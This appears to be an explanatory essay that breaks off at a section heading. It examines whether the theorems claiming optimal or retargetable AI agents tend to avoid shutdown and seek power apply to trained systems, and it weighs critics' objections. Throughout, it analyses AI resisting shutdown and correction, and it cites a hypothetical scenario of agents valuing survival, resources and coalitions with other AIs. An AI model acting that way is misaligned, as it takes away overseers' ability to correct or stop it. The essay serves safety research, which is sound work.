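# Do trained AI systems acquire the kinds of goals that power-seeking theorems assume?

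## The objection and the terms it uses

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what an ideal agent would do across a very wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in a conference volume in 2021. Roughly, they showed that in many environments with a shutdown state, most goals make it optimal for the agent to avoid that state and keep its options open. Writers who worry about advanced AI cite such results as a reason to expect that future systems may resist human control. The main objection is that "most" refers to goals in the abstract, whereas a real system gets whatever goals it has from training, which may heavily favour some goals.

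An example in the philosopher David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) shows where the two sides disagree. From its starting point, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two spots beyond the doorway, and the agent cannot come back out. If it values shutdown at 3, each left-hand spot at 2, each right-hand spot at 1, and everything else at 0, it will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the right-hand 1s makes it go right, and swapping the 3 with one of the left-hand 2s instead makes it go left. Most ways of rearranging the values lead the agent away from shutdown.

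Thorstad accepts the count but denies that we can learn much from it, because the agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Whether it could easily have ended up with shuffled values depends on how it learned its values. Training does not pick an agent's goal at random, and the model does not include learning.

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. In a footnote, they grant that their "most" gives every shuffled version the same weight, and that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. They add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but may still find it hard to find one without bad incentives. So both sides agree that some goals are more likely than others, but they disagree about how much of the conclusion still holds given that.

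### The vocabulary of the theorems

The eight places in Thorstad's example and the moves between them form a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP models an environment as a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. These probabilities depend only on the current state and the chosen action. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can never leave.

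A reward function assigns a number to each state. In the theorems it stands for the agent's goal, so the list of 3s, 2s, 1s and 0s above is one complete goal.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. An optimal policy earns the most reward possible, and the 2021 theorems describe only agents that follow one. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they leave extending the theorems to learned policies for future work.

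The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures an agent's patience. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. Under the shuffled goal in which shutdown is worth 1 and one right-hand spot is worth 3, shutting down gives a reward of 1 at every step from the next one onwards, while going right gives nothing at the doorway and then 3 at every later step. Going right gives more total discounted reward exactly when 3γ is greater than 1, so an agent with γ below 1/3 still shuts itself down. The theorem about shutdown concerns the most patient agent, which maximises its average reward over an endless future.

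Instrumental convergence is the older, less formal idea behind the power-seeking theorems. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Thorstad splits Bostrom's version into two claims, first that certain means would raise the chances of success for a wide range of goals, and second that a wide range of agents would in fact pursue those means. The first claim supports the second less than it seems to, because agents usually care about several things at once. For example, Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even though money would help him with many of his goals.

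### How training works, and two meanings of "reward"

A neural network computes its outputs with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. In gradient descent, a training program scores the network's output, calculates which small change to each parameter would improve the score, and makes those changes. The program repeats this many times, without anyone choosing a goal from a list and installing it in the network.

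Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model that has already learned to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people. People compare or rate the model's outputs, and developers typically train a second model to predict these judgments. They then train the language model further to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

In the theorems, the reward function is the goal, but in training, the reward is a signal that the program uses to update the network, and the network may come to pursue something else. Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* illustrates this with a system that earns reward for picking up trash. The reward strengthens whatever routines for spotting, seeking and putting away trash were active when it arrived, which is different from giving the system a love of reward or tidiness. From here on, "training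 reward" means the signal, and "learned goal" means whatever outcomes the trained system pursues, if any.

A system can learn goals that differ from the reward function its designers wrote, in ways that matter for power-seeking. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, the dissertation that collects the theorems, Turner (2022) imagines agents that are rewarded only for completing tasks. They come to value staying alive, gaining resources and forming coalitions with other AI systems, because these things went along with success in training. Turner offers the scenario as an illustration and says that it probably will not happen in detail. But it shows that the objection involves two distributions, one over the reward functions that designers write and one over the goals that systems have when training ends. The remark that designers try to specify good rewards bears on the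 first distribution but settles little about the second, which is the subject of Thorstad's complaint.

### Why "most goals" needs a measure

Even with eight states there is a continuum of reward functions, since the reward for each state can be any real number. The set of reward functions that make shutdown optimal and the set that make it a mistake are both infinite, and they have the same number of members. Saying that "most" reward functions have some property therefore requires a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of reward functions a share of the total weight.

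Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They observe that going left is optimal with probability 1 if all the weight is on a function that rewards a single state on the left, and with probability 0 if it is all on a function that rewards a state on the right. What optimal policies tend to do therefore seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about the goal. They address this by comparing each reward function with its own shuffled versions, all weighted equally.

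A simpler case shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a patient agent can settle in one of three places: shutdown, room A or room B. If the reward for each place is drawn independently from the same distribution, each has a one in three chance of being the best, so two thirds of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. Now suppose a training method produces agents that prefer shutdown in nine runs out of ten. Most agents trained that way accept shutdown, even though most goals favour avoiding it. Both can be true because the first "most" is measured by how often training produces a goal, and the second by how likely the random draw is to produce it.

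The share of goals that favour shutdown also depends on how the environment is described. If room A is divided into ten separate positions, each with its own independent draw, there are twelve places to settle, and the share drops from 1/3 to 1/12 even though the training method has not changed.

Belrose and Pope raise a general form of this worry in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They attack the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. If one divides them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event gets a probability of one half. Belrose and Pope say the principle works for dice because people build dice to land on each face equally often. They are criticizing an argument about AI systems that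 would scheme against their developers, not the power-seeking theorems.

This objection doesn't undermine the theorems as mathematics, because their measure is explicit. It challenges the step from the mathematics to a forecast. Turner's dissertation takes that step in its abstract: since most agent goals conflict with ours, "the agent would very probably resist correction". This moves from a count over goals ("most") to a prediction about a trained machine ("very probably"), and the inference needs a premise that connects the two.

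### Why having some goal predicts nothing

If goals can be about anything at all, showing that every competent system must have a goal does not show that it will seek power. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, from AI Impacts, shows that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function (a rule that scores outcomes). To construct such a function, take everything a system did over its entire existence, and assign that exact history the value 1 and every other possible history the value 0. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind, and so does one that enters the shutdown state without resisting.

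Coherence arguments are proofs that an agent with consistent preferences acts as if it maximised expected utility. In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah, who later co-authored the 2021 theorems, argued that these proofs cannot show that a system will be goal-directed in the everyday sense, because they apply just as well to systems that are not.

The theorems are not empty in this way because they use a narrower kind of goal. Their reward functions assign numbers to states rather than whole histories, which rules some behaviour out. For example, an agent in the right-hand room could hop back and forth between the two spots forever. No assignment of numbers to the spots makes this strictly better than staying at the better one, but a utility function over histories can rank it above every other behaviour.

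That leaves open whether trained systems have goals of the narrower kind. A reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, calls the argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. The title of an essay from AI Impacts, *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, states a similar view. Training might supply the missing premise. Scoring a system on the outcomes it brings about will tend to weed out a preference for running in circles, and what remains may look more like preferences over outcomes. This is plausible, but it needs support from evidence about training.

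### Three questions

The objection that trained systems do not get their goals from a hat contains three separate questions:

1. Does training produce goals at all?
2. If it does, how are those goals distributed?
3. Does the theorems' conclusion depend on that distribution?

Thorstad mentions the question of whether AI agents have and optimise goals, says the answer may not be obvious, and leaves it aside. Belrose and Pope make it central. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that a system has an underlying goal that explains its behaviour. On their own view, goal reductionism, a network learns habits that different contexts trigger, and "goal" is a label people attach to patterns in the resulting behaviour. A reductionist can still ask which patterns appear after training and how often, so the question of distribution arises on either view. But a reductionist has no reason to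 expect the network to contain a separate slot that training could fill with any goal.

Dependence on the distribution can weaken the critics' objection, because an uneven distribution does not by itself overturn a claim about "most". With three places to settle, training must more than double the relative weight of the goals that favour shutdown before they become the majority. With twelve places, it must multiply that weight by more than eleven. If the number of alternatives matters in this way, training must favour shutdown more strongly in a world with more options. Thorstad thinks the number does not matter in this way, because giving a decent person more crimes to choose from barely raises the chance that the person commits one. Much of the dispute is about which of these views fits a trained network.

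A proof can show what follows from a given distribution of goals, or how far the distribution can change before the conclusion fails, but it cannot show which goals gradient descent produces in a network. Turner and colleagues say that their results do not prove that hypothetical superintelligent agents will seek power. Philosophical argument can clarify what counts as a goal and expose a bad inference from counting to probability, but it cannot establish how often training produces each kind of goal. Turner changed his mind on some points in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. Such changes are a useful guide to which assumptions are weak, though they add no new data about trained systems.

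Experiments come closer to measuring a distribution of goals. Researchers can train many small agents, place them in situations where the intended goal and alternative goals would lead to different actions, and record what each agent does. But the results may not hold for much larger systems. Studying deployed language models avoids this problem, since these are the systems people are worried about, but outsiders seldom know exactly how a developer trained them, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in a test.

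## What the 2021 theorems assume about reward functions

An early draft of the 2021 theorems covered only goals whose rewards are IID (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each state's reward is drawn separately from the same distribution. Turner and colleagues wrote at the time that they could prove little of interest without that assumption, because a tailored distribution could make any part of an environment attractive. The published theorems cover every distribution over reward functions, including tailored ones. This only partly answers the complaint that training does not pick goals at random, because the theorems compare each distribution with rearranged versions of itself and count every version equally.

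### The options in an environment

Turner and colleagues first describe what an agent can do, leaving aside what it wants. In a smaller version of the environment in Thorstad's example, the agent can start by shutting down for good or by going through a doorway into a room with two spots, A and B. It can't stop in the doorway, but it can stay at either spot forever.

A visit distribution lists how often a policy visits each state, with a visit after t steps counted as γ^t of a visit. If γ is 0.9, a policy that shuts down at once has 1 for the start state and 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ... = 9 for the shutdown state. A policy that heads for A has 1 for the start state, 0.9 for the doorway and 8.1 for A. A policy's total discounted reward under some goal is the sum, over all states, of the number on its list times the reward for that state.

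The lists depend only on the environment and the discount rate, and the goal determines which list is best. Some lists, such as the one for hopping between A and B forever, can never be the only best one. Turner and colleagues call these lists dominated, and removing them never changes how well an optimal agent can do.

### POWER

The POWER of a state is the average, over a distribution of reward functions, of how well an optimal agent can do from that state. In symbols:

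POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, E is the average over the chosen distribution of such functions, and V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent starting in state s can get. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and its choices can't change that reward. The remaining sum covers an infinite future starting one step later, and the factor (1 − γ)/γ turns it into an average per step.

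If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end such as the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2. An agent there gets the same reward x at every step, so V* is x/(1 − γ). Subtracting x leaves γx/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves x, which averages 1/2.

At the doorway, the agent goes to the better spot and stays there, so by the same steps, POWER is the average of the larger of two draws. Both draws fall below x with probability x², so the larger one averages 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. The doorway's POWER is therefore 2/3 at every discount rate. With k spots instead of two, it would be k/(k + 1), so each extra spot adds less than the one before, and ten spots give 10/11.

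Turner and colleagues say that one action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. In this example, walking through the doorway seeks more POWER than shutting down.

These values depend on the distribution. If it contains only one goal, which gives shutdown a reward of 1 and everything else 0, then the shutdown state has a POWER of 1 and the doorway has a POWER of 0. This follows from the definition, but hardly anyone would say that a machine becomes powerful by switching itself off. An essay on the Alignment Forum, *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies*, objects more generally that parts of the formalism do not match the intuitive concepts. Its author thinks this mismatch matters when the aim is to deduce how future AI systems will behave, but not when the aim is only to prove a theorem.

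POWER also counts options that the agent would never find. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues note that some policy has you choosing the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win. They compare two neighbouring states, which I will call A and B. State A has 10^(10^10) actions, of which one leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the others lead to a third. In state B, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. With uniform rewards, POWER is 3/4 in A and 2/3 in B. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly miss the two rare final states in A, so using what it has learned, it can expect a reward of 1/2 in A and 2/3 in B. Turner and colleagues define a variant of POWER based on the best policy the agent knows about, but their main theorems concern agents that act optimally.

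### Orbits

The orbit of a goal consists of all its shuffled, or permuted, versions, including the goal itself.

Suppose a patient agent can end up in one of three states, shutdown, A or B, and its goal makes them worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Shutdown is worth 10 in two of the six possible assignments. In the other four, A or B is worth 10, so the agent does best by avoiding shutdown.

The same argument works for rewards other than 10, 5 and 0. If shutdown is the single best ending under a goal, swapping the rewards for shutdown and A gives a goal under which the agent should survive. Repeating the swap restores the original goal, so different goals that favour shutdown always produce different goals that favour survival. The orbit must therefore contain at least as many goals that favour survival as favour shutdown. Swapping the rewards for shutdown and B instead gives a second goal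 that favours survival for each one that favours shutdown, which explains the ratio of four to two.

This argument applies within every orbit, including the orbit of a carefully designed goal. Unless a goal values all endings equally, some of its rearrangements will not favour shutdown. Because the result holds for each orbit, it is stronger than a claim about half of all goals taken together, which would allow some orbits to consist mostly of goals that favour shutdown.

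The published theorems apply the same operation to probability distributions over goals. If a distribution representing someone's beliefs about the agent's goal makes large rewards for A likely, permuting it can produce a distribution that makes large rewards for shutdown likely. A distribution's orbit is the set of all distributions that can be produced by permuting it. A known goal is the special case in which one reward function has all of the probability.

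Turner and colleagues then define what it means for one quantity to be at least as large as another "for most" distributions. In every orbit, the first quantity must be strictly larger for at least as many distributions as the second is. Ties are ignored, and an even split is enough. "Most" is therefore weaker here than in ordinary English, although in a particular environment the majority can be much larger than the definition requires.

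### What the theorems prove

The main results differ in which options they compare and in how patient the agent has to be.

Proposition 6.6 compares two states. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every undominated option available from the first state into an option available from the second. The second state then contains a copy of the first one's options and has at least as much POWER for most distributions. Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. If the options after one action contain a copy of the options after the other, then, under some conditions on which states the agent can reach, the first action tends to seek more POWER and to be optimal. Both propositions hold at every discount rate.

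The copy must also match in timing, which it does not in the one-room example. An agent that shuts down reaches its final state after one step, while an agent that chooses A passes through the doorway first. No swap can turn a list with two entries into a list with three. If the agent could stay in the doorway, the copy would exist and Proposition 6.9 would apply.

With IID rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that survival is optimal is 1/2 + γ/6. Per step, and ignoring the start, shutdown is worth its own reward S, and the room is worth (1 − γ)D + γM, where D is the reward for the doorway and M is the larger of the rewards for A and B. Survival is optimal when S is below the room's value. Because S is uniform between 0 and 1, the chance of this equals the room's value, which averages (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 across reward functions. The probability is close to 1/2 when γ is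 near 0 and rises towards 2/3 as γ approaches 1.

Theorem 6.13 covers the patient end of that range. It compares policies only by the share of time they spend in each state in the long run. In the long run, an agent that shuts down spends all its time shut down, and an agent that chooses A spends all its time at A, so the doorway no longer prevents the two options from matching. Suppose that one set of long-run options contains a copy of another, and that neither set shares any states with the remaining options. Then, for most distributions, the larger set is at least as likely to contain the best option.

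Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent has somewhere else to stay, it tends not to end up in that state. This applies to shutdown just as it applies to idling forever in the exact centre of a room or settling into any one specific way of surviving. Shutdown differs from these because the agent can't leave it. A robot can cross the centre of the room on its way to somewhere better, but it must avoid shutdown entirely to end up anywhere else.

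Pac-Man, with its maze and ghosts but without its usual score, illustrates the result in a larger environment. If a ghost will kill Pac-Man immediately when he moves left, that move leads to only one final screen, while moving right leaves many later endings open. Any goal that makes the immediate death best has rearrangements that make some later ending best. For a patient player, most goals therefore favour moving right.

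The size of the majority depends on how many endings are available. Thorstad's full example has two rooms and eight states, and the goal assigns the states one 3, two 2s, two 1s and three 0s. These numbers can be arranged in 1,680 ways. For a fully patient agent, shutdown is the only best ending in 270 of them, worse than entering one of the rooms in 1,278, and tied for best in 132. If no two endings are worth the same, and there are n ways to survive and one way to shut down, survival is best in n/(n + 1) of the arrangements.

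A weak definition of "most" can therefore support a strong claim in a rich environment. In his dissertation, Turner responds to the suggestion that people could just turn off an AI that does something bad by saying that "the vast majority of objective functions" will give higher scores to plans that avoid shutdown. As a statement about rearrangements, this is right in a world with billions of ways to stay active and only one way to be off. But it depends on treating shutdown as a single state. A factory keeps running after someone switches off one of its robots, and a goal about the state of the factory could assign different values to many situations in which the robot is off. If there were as many of these outcomes as outcomes in which the robot stays on, equal numbers of rearrangements would favor each.

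### When seeking POWER is a detour

The action that leads to the most POWER is not always the one most likely to be optimal, although the title of the 2021 paper might suggest that it is. In Appendix B, Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent can go north or north-east. With uniform IID rewards and a fully patient agent, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, but north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3.

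One layout that produces these numbers has a hall to the north and a library to the north-east. The hall leads to the library, and the library leads to a garden. The agent can stay in any of the three. From the hall it can reach all three, but from the library it can reach only two. Its POWER at the hall is therefore the average of the largest of three draws, or 3/4. But going through the hall only delays an agent that wants to end up in the library or the garden, so it should go north only if the hall is the best of the three places, which happens one time in three.

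Proposition 6.9 does not cover this case because the agent can reach the library and the garden after either action, and the proposition's conditions exclude that kind of overlap. Theorem 6.13 still applies to where the agent ends up, but not to its first step. The distinction matters little for shutdown, since shutting down is never a way to reach another outcome. It matters more when people use "power" to mean money, influence or computing hardware, because an agent can do without a resource that would help with many goals if it has a quicker route to its own goal.

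The published theorems concern keeping options open and staying out of states like shutdown. They do not show that optimal agents gather resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture, extrapolating from what they proved, that very patient agents tend to do this. Anyone who cites the theorems as evidence of a drive to acquire money or territory is relying on that conjecture.

### Where equal weights come back

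Turner and colleagues call their equal weighting of an orbit's members the counting measure. The table shows the earlier three-ending example, first with equal weights and then with weights that might describe a training method strongly favouring shutdown.

| Value of shutdown | Value of A | Value of B | Best ending | Equal weights | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown | 1/6 | 0.40 |
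| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown | 1/6 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | A | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | A | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | B | 1/6 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | B | 1/6 | 0.05 |

Shutdown is optimal with probability 1/3 under equal weights and 0.8 under the uneven weights. The theorem still holds, because survival is optimal for four of the six goals, but it doesn't describe what this training method usually produces.

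The version for distributions applies to the uneven weights directly, but it counts possible training methods equally, just as the other version counts possible goals equally. Swapping A and B leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only three members. One favours shutdown, one favours A to the same degree, and one favours B to the same degree. Survival is optimal with probability 0.2 under the first and 0.9 under each of the others. Two of the three members therefore make survival more likely than shutdown, as the theorem requires, but the actual training method is the one that favours shutdown.

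For an IID distribution, the theorem does give an ordinary probability. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, exchanging the states leaves the overall distribution unchanged, so it is the only member of its orbit (Lemma B.3 in the paper). The theorem's claim holds for at least half of the members of an orbit, so it must hold for this one. Under IID rewards, survival is therefore at least as likely to be optimal as shutdown, provided that the environment has the right structure.

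A distribution can be alone in its orbit even if its rewards aren't independent. The equal-we¡ghts distribution in the table is an example, since A can't be worth 10 if shutdown already is. The probabilities only have to stay the same when states are swapped. A training process with this symmetry would be exactly as likely to produce a given goal as the same goal with the values of shutdown and some other ending swapped. A developer who rewards a system for stopping when told to is trying to break that symmetry.

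In section 7 of the paper, Turner and colleagues write that, in the absence of prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking when their conditions hold. This expectation follows from their count of reward functions if all the rearrangements are equally likely, but not knowing how an agent got its goal is no reason to think they are. Belrose and Pope reject this kind of step when they criticise the principle of indifference. But Turner and colleagues do not rest their case there, because in the next sentence they count designers' good intentions as prior information.

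If training favours simple goals, goals also shouldn't get equal weight. How much of the result still holds then depends on how much longer a goal's description becomes when the goal is rearranged.

### Goals about states

The results also depend on the theorems' restriction to goals about states, which leaves out goals about whole histories.

Suppose an agent first chooses whether to cut a lamp's wire, then twice sets the lamp's switch to on or off. It can see the lamp and the wire. If it cuts the wire, the switch still moves, but the lamp stays dark. Cutting the wire is a mild version of shutdown, because it takes away the agent's influence over what happens next.

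Suppose the goal concerns only the final situation. There is one ending with a cut wire and two with an intact wire, since the lamp can be on or off. Among goals that value every ending differently, 2/3 favour leaving the wire alone. If the goal instead concerns everything the agent sees along the way, there are four possible histories with an intact wire and still only one with a cut wire, so the share rises to 4/5. But if the goal also concerns the agent's own movements, there are four histories with an intact wire and four with a cut wire, because the agent can still move the switch on and off in four different ways after the wire is cut. A goal might rank one of those above everything else. The share therefore falls to 1/2, and goals no longer tend to favour preserving the agent's influence.

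The same thing can happen in a Markov decision process if its states include a log of every action so far. An agent that has lost all its influence but can still press buttons then reaches new states as quickly as an agent that can change the world, because the log records each press. Under IID rewards, the two agents have the same POWER.

This does not refute the theorems, since most people who worry about AI have in mind systems whose goals concern outcomes, and goals that depend on arbitrary sequences of button presses are irrelevant to such systems. But training would have to produce goals about outcomes. If an agent instead aims to carry out each step in an approved way, wherever the steps lead, the 2021 theorems cover its goal only when the states include the steps taken. Including them can remove the asymmetry that the theorems rely on.

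Real reward functions are also usually much less flexible than the ones in the theorems. A developer might reward a robot for the number of clean rooms, so that every state with three clean rooms gets the same reward, whatever the colour of the curtains. Most rearrangements of these rewards would give the same reward to states that have nothing in common. The resulting reward functions are mathematically valid, but nobody could define them in terms of clean rooms.

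### What the authors say about real agents

Besides the gap between learned and optimal policies, Turner and colleagues warn that many real tasks are only partially observable. In a Markov decision process, the agent knows the full current state, but a household robot can't see behind a closed door. The theorems also assume that there are finitely many states and that the environment contains the right copies of options. Many reinforcement learning environments contain these copies, but a randomly generated one usually won't. Of these restrictions, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax the one to optimal agents by extending the argument to a much broader class of decision procedures.

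The distribution of goals is a different kind of limitation, because a more general theorem would not remove it. In the early draft, Turner and colleagues raised the possibility that seeking power might rarely be optimal for goals drawn from more plausible distributions, but they suspected that this was not the case. Their examples were rewards for cleaning a room, making coffee and creating a vaccine against a deadly virus. A deactivated agent can't collect any of these rewards, so staying active seems optimal for all three.

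That argument is based on the requirements of tasks that people actually want done, not on orbits. This makes it more relevant to trained systems than the count is, but it proves less, because it covers only the goals that someone has thought to check. It also depends on how one writes the reward. An agent that gets a reward each time it makes coffee does better the longer it keeps running, whereas one that gets a reward for a single cup, followed by a larger reward for being off, should make the coffee and shut down.

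In the same draft, the authors say their concern is that most reward functions induce power-seeking, so for patient, optimal agents, we should have a specific reason to believe that a particular reward function is safe. They are not worried that people will build powerful agents with randomly selected goals. On this reading, the theorems identify what developers need to show, but do not estimate how likely a trained system is to resist shutdown. This conclusion is more modest than the forecast in the abstract of Turner's dissertation, and the mathematics supports it better. If exchanging two rewards can turn a safe goal into an unsafe one, even well-intentioned developers need some grounds for thinking that their mistakes will not have that effect.

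It is harder to say what would count as a specific reason. Rewarding a system thousands of times for accepting correction seems to provide one, at least for situations like those in training. It is weaker evidence about new situations, where two learned goals that agreed throughout training may favour different actions. The 2021 model doesn't include training, so it can't be used to estimate how much such evidence is worth. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines what this and similar theorems can contribute to the case that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

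## Retargetable training: the 2022 extension beyond optimal agents

The 2021 theorems cover only agents that follow an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker property, retargetability. A decision procedure is retargetable if rearranging its inputs can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. The procedure can be a whole training run, and its input can be the reward the developer uses.

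The 2022 extension brings the mathematics closer to real systems because the theorem no longer assumes that a system adopts its training reward as its goal. It requires only that different training rewards lead to different behaviour, whatever happens inside the network. But in the theorem, "most" now means most training rewards, so the result doesn't directly show how often training produces each learned goal.

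### What makes a procedure retargetable

Suppose Pac-Man can be eaten by a ghost at once, end up with a cherry, or end up with an apple. Let the set A contain only the death, and let B contain the two fruit outcomes. The procedure takes an input θ, and p(B | θ) is the probability that it picks an outcome in B given θ. The input can be a list of values for the three outcomes, but it doesn't have to be. One of Turner and Tadepalli's example procedures takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost only if the number is 1.

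A procedure is "simply retargetable" from A to B if a single permutation turns every input θ that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. For an agent that always takes the most valuable outcome, swapping the values of death and the cherry works, because if death had the highest value before the swap, the cherry has it afterwards.

Many procedures have this property without being good at achieving high-value outcomes. The table gives the probability of ending up with a fruit when the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Each column covers two of the six orders, because the two fruits can take the remaining values in either order.

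| Procedure | Death worth 10 | Death worth 5 | Death worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Always pick death ("stubborn") | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Boltzmann choice picks each outcome with probability proportional to e raised to that outcome's value, so better outcomes are more likely but never certain. Like the agents that take the best or the worst outcome, it favours fruit in four of the six orders and death in two. The agent that accepts anything worth at least 3 favours fruit in two orders and is undecided in the other four. Turner and Tadepalli prove more generally that if the larger set contains copies of the smaller one, the tendency appears in every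 procedure whose choice depends only on the expected values of the options. An agent that tries to do as badly as possible is as likely to avoid the ghost as one that tries to do well.

The stubborn procedure is the exception. It picks death whatever its input, so no rearrangement can move it.

The procedure that picks among all outcomes at random also ignores its input, yet it counts as retargetable. The definition only restricts what happens to inputs that favour A, and this procedure has none. A procedure that always picked the cherry would qualify for the same reason. So being retargetable requires only the absence of a fixed preference for A, which is less than the word suggests. The random procedure picks a final outcome and then carries out a plan to reach it, which differs from pressing random buttons because that would probably get Pac-Man killed early.

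### The three conditions and the proof

Simple retargetability guarantees only that at least as many arrangements favour B as favour A. To get a larger majority, Turner and Tadepalli define a procedure as n-fold retargetable if, for each orbit, one can choose n permutations that meet three conditions:

1. Applied to any input in the orbit that favours A, each permutation gives an input that favours B.
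2. Each of these new inputs belongs to Θ, the set of inputs under consideration.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same new input, even when one applies them to different starting inputs.

By Theorem 3.6, if a procedure is n-fold retargetable, at least n times as many inputs in Θ favour B as favour A in every orbit.

The proof counts the inputs that favour B. Suppose k inputs in an orbit favour A. Applying the first permutation to them gives k inputs that favour B, all of them in Θ. These k inputs are all different because a permutation can be undone. The second permutation gives another k inputs that favour B, and none of them were in the first batch because different permutations never produce the same input. Together, n permutations give nk different inputs that favour B. In the Pac-Man example, k is 2 and n is 2, so at least four of the six orders favour fruit.

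Turner and colleagues had conjectured in 2021 that larger sets of options produce proportionally larger majorities, and this argument is the core of the proof. If going right gives access to 500 copies of what going left offers, at least 500 times as many arrangements favour going right as going left.

The count fails without the ban on overlaps. Suppose a procedure takes the numbers 1, 2 and 3 in some order. It favours A for the orders 132, 213 and 321, and B for the orders 123, 231 and 312. Swapping the first number with either of the others always turns an order that favours A into one that favours B, so each A order has two B partners. If no partners were shared, B orders would outnumber A orders two to one. But each B order is the partner of two A orders, so there are three of each.

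The condition on Θ matters most for the dispute about training. Θ can be limited to rewards that a developer might plausibly use, as long as every plausible reward leading to A has n plausible rearrangements leading to B. But the theorem still gives equal weight to every reward left in an orbit, while a developer who nearly always picks rewards that lead to A will nearly always get A.

### Montezuma's Revenge

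To show how the theorem applies to learned behaviour, Turner and Tadepalli analyse *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple, avoids traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. Points are rare, which makes the game hard for reinforcement learning. Their analysis consists of proofs and informal arguments, and they trained no agents for it.

The first example is the opening move, when the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose a learner makes 100 attempts, usually repeating the action that has worked best so far, but choosing one of the other four at random with probability ε. It then settles on the action with the highest reward it has seen. The chance that this is the best of the five is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^100, or about 0.92 when ε is 0.1. Moving the highest reward from "down" to any of the other four actions therefore usually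 changes which action it learns. Four times as many arrangements of the rewards lead to some other action as lead to "down".

But this doesn't establish whether the player survives. Suppose that every action except "down" leads to death. A learner retargetable across actions will then tend to die, because four of the five actions are fatal. A learner retargetable across final outcomes will tend to go down, because staying alive gives access to far more outcomes. Both conclusions follow from the same theorem, applied to permutations of actions in the first case and of final outcomes in the second. Someone who applies the result to a trained system has to show that changing the training reward redirects the system's long-term results, not only its individual moves. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

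The next case is whether the player leaves the first room within 1,000 steps. If every possible final screen can have its own reward, an agent that gets the best screen has a strong tendency to leave. Far more screens require leaving than staying, because they can show other rooms, different scores and different sets of items. Reward assignments that favor leaving outnumber those that favor staying by a factor of at least the ratio of leaving screens to staying screens, rounded down.

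Nobody writes a separate reward for every screen, and most such rewards would look like noise to a person. Turner and Tadepalli also consider rewards that are weighted sums of four features: the numbers of keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end. A developer chooses the weights. A player who stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing, while one who leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, among other combinations. Swapping the key's weight with any of the other three gives three permutations, so at least three times as many arrangements of the weights favour leaving as favour staying.

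That is a much smaller majority than the one for separate screens, but the count understates how strongly the game favours leaving. Turner and Tadepalli note that a player who explores three more rooms can finish with both the key and a sword. If both weights are positive, this beats having only the key, so an agent that finds this combination will leave whichever weight is larger. Leaving is favoured this strongly because the game puts nearly everything worth having outside the first room.

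The sign of the weights matters more than their order. If all four are negative, the best outcome is to finish with nothing, which the player can do by standing still. If all four are zero, training receives no signal, and Turner and Tadepalli expect the learned policy to stay in the room. Rearranging four zeros changes nothing, so if training on zero reward leads the player to stay, no set of inputs that includes the all-zero weights can meet the conditions.

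### How features change the count

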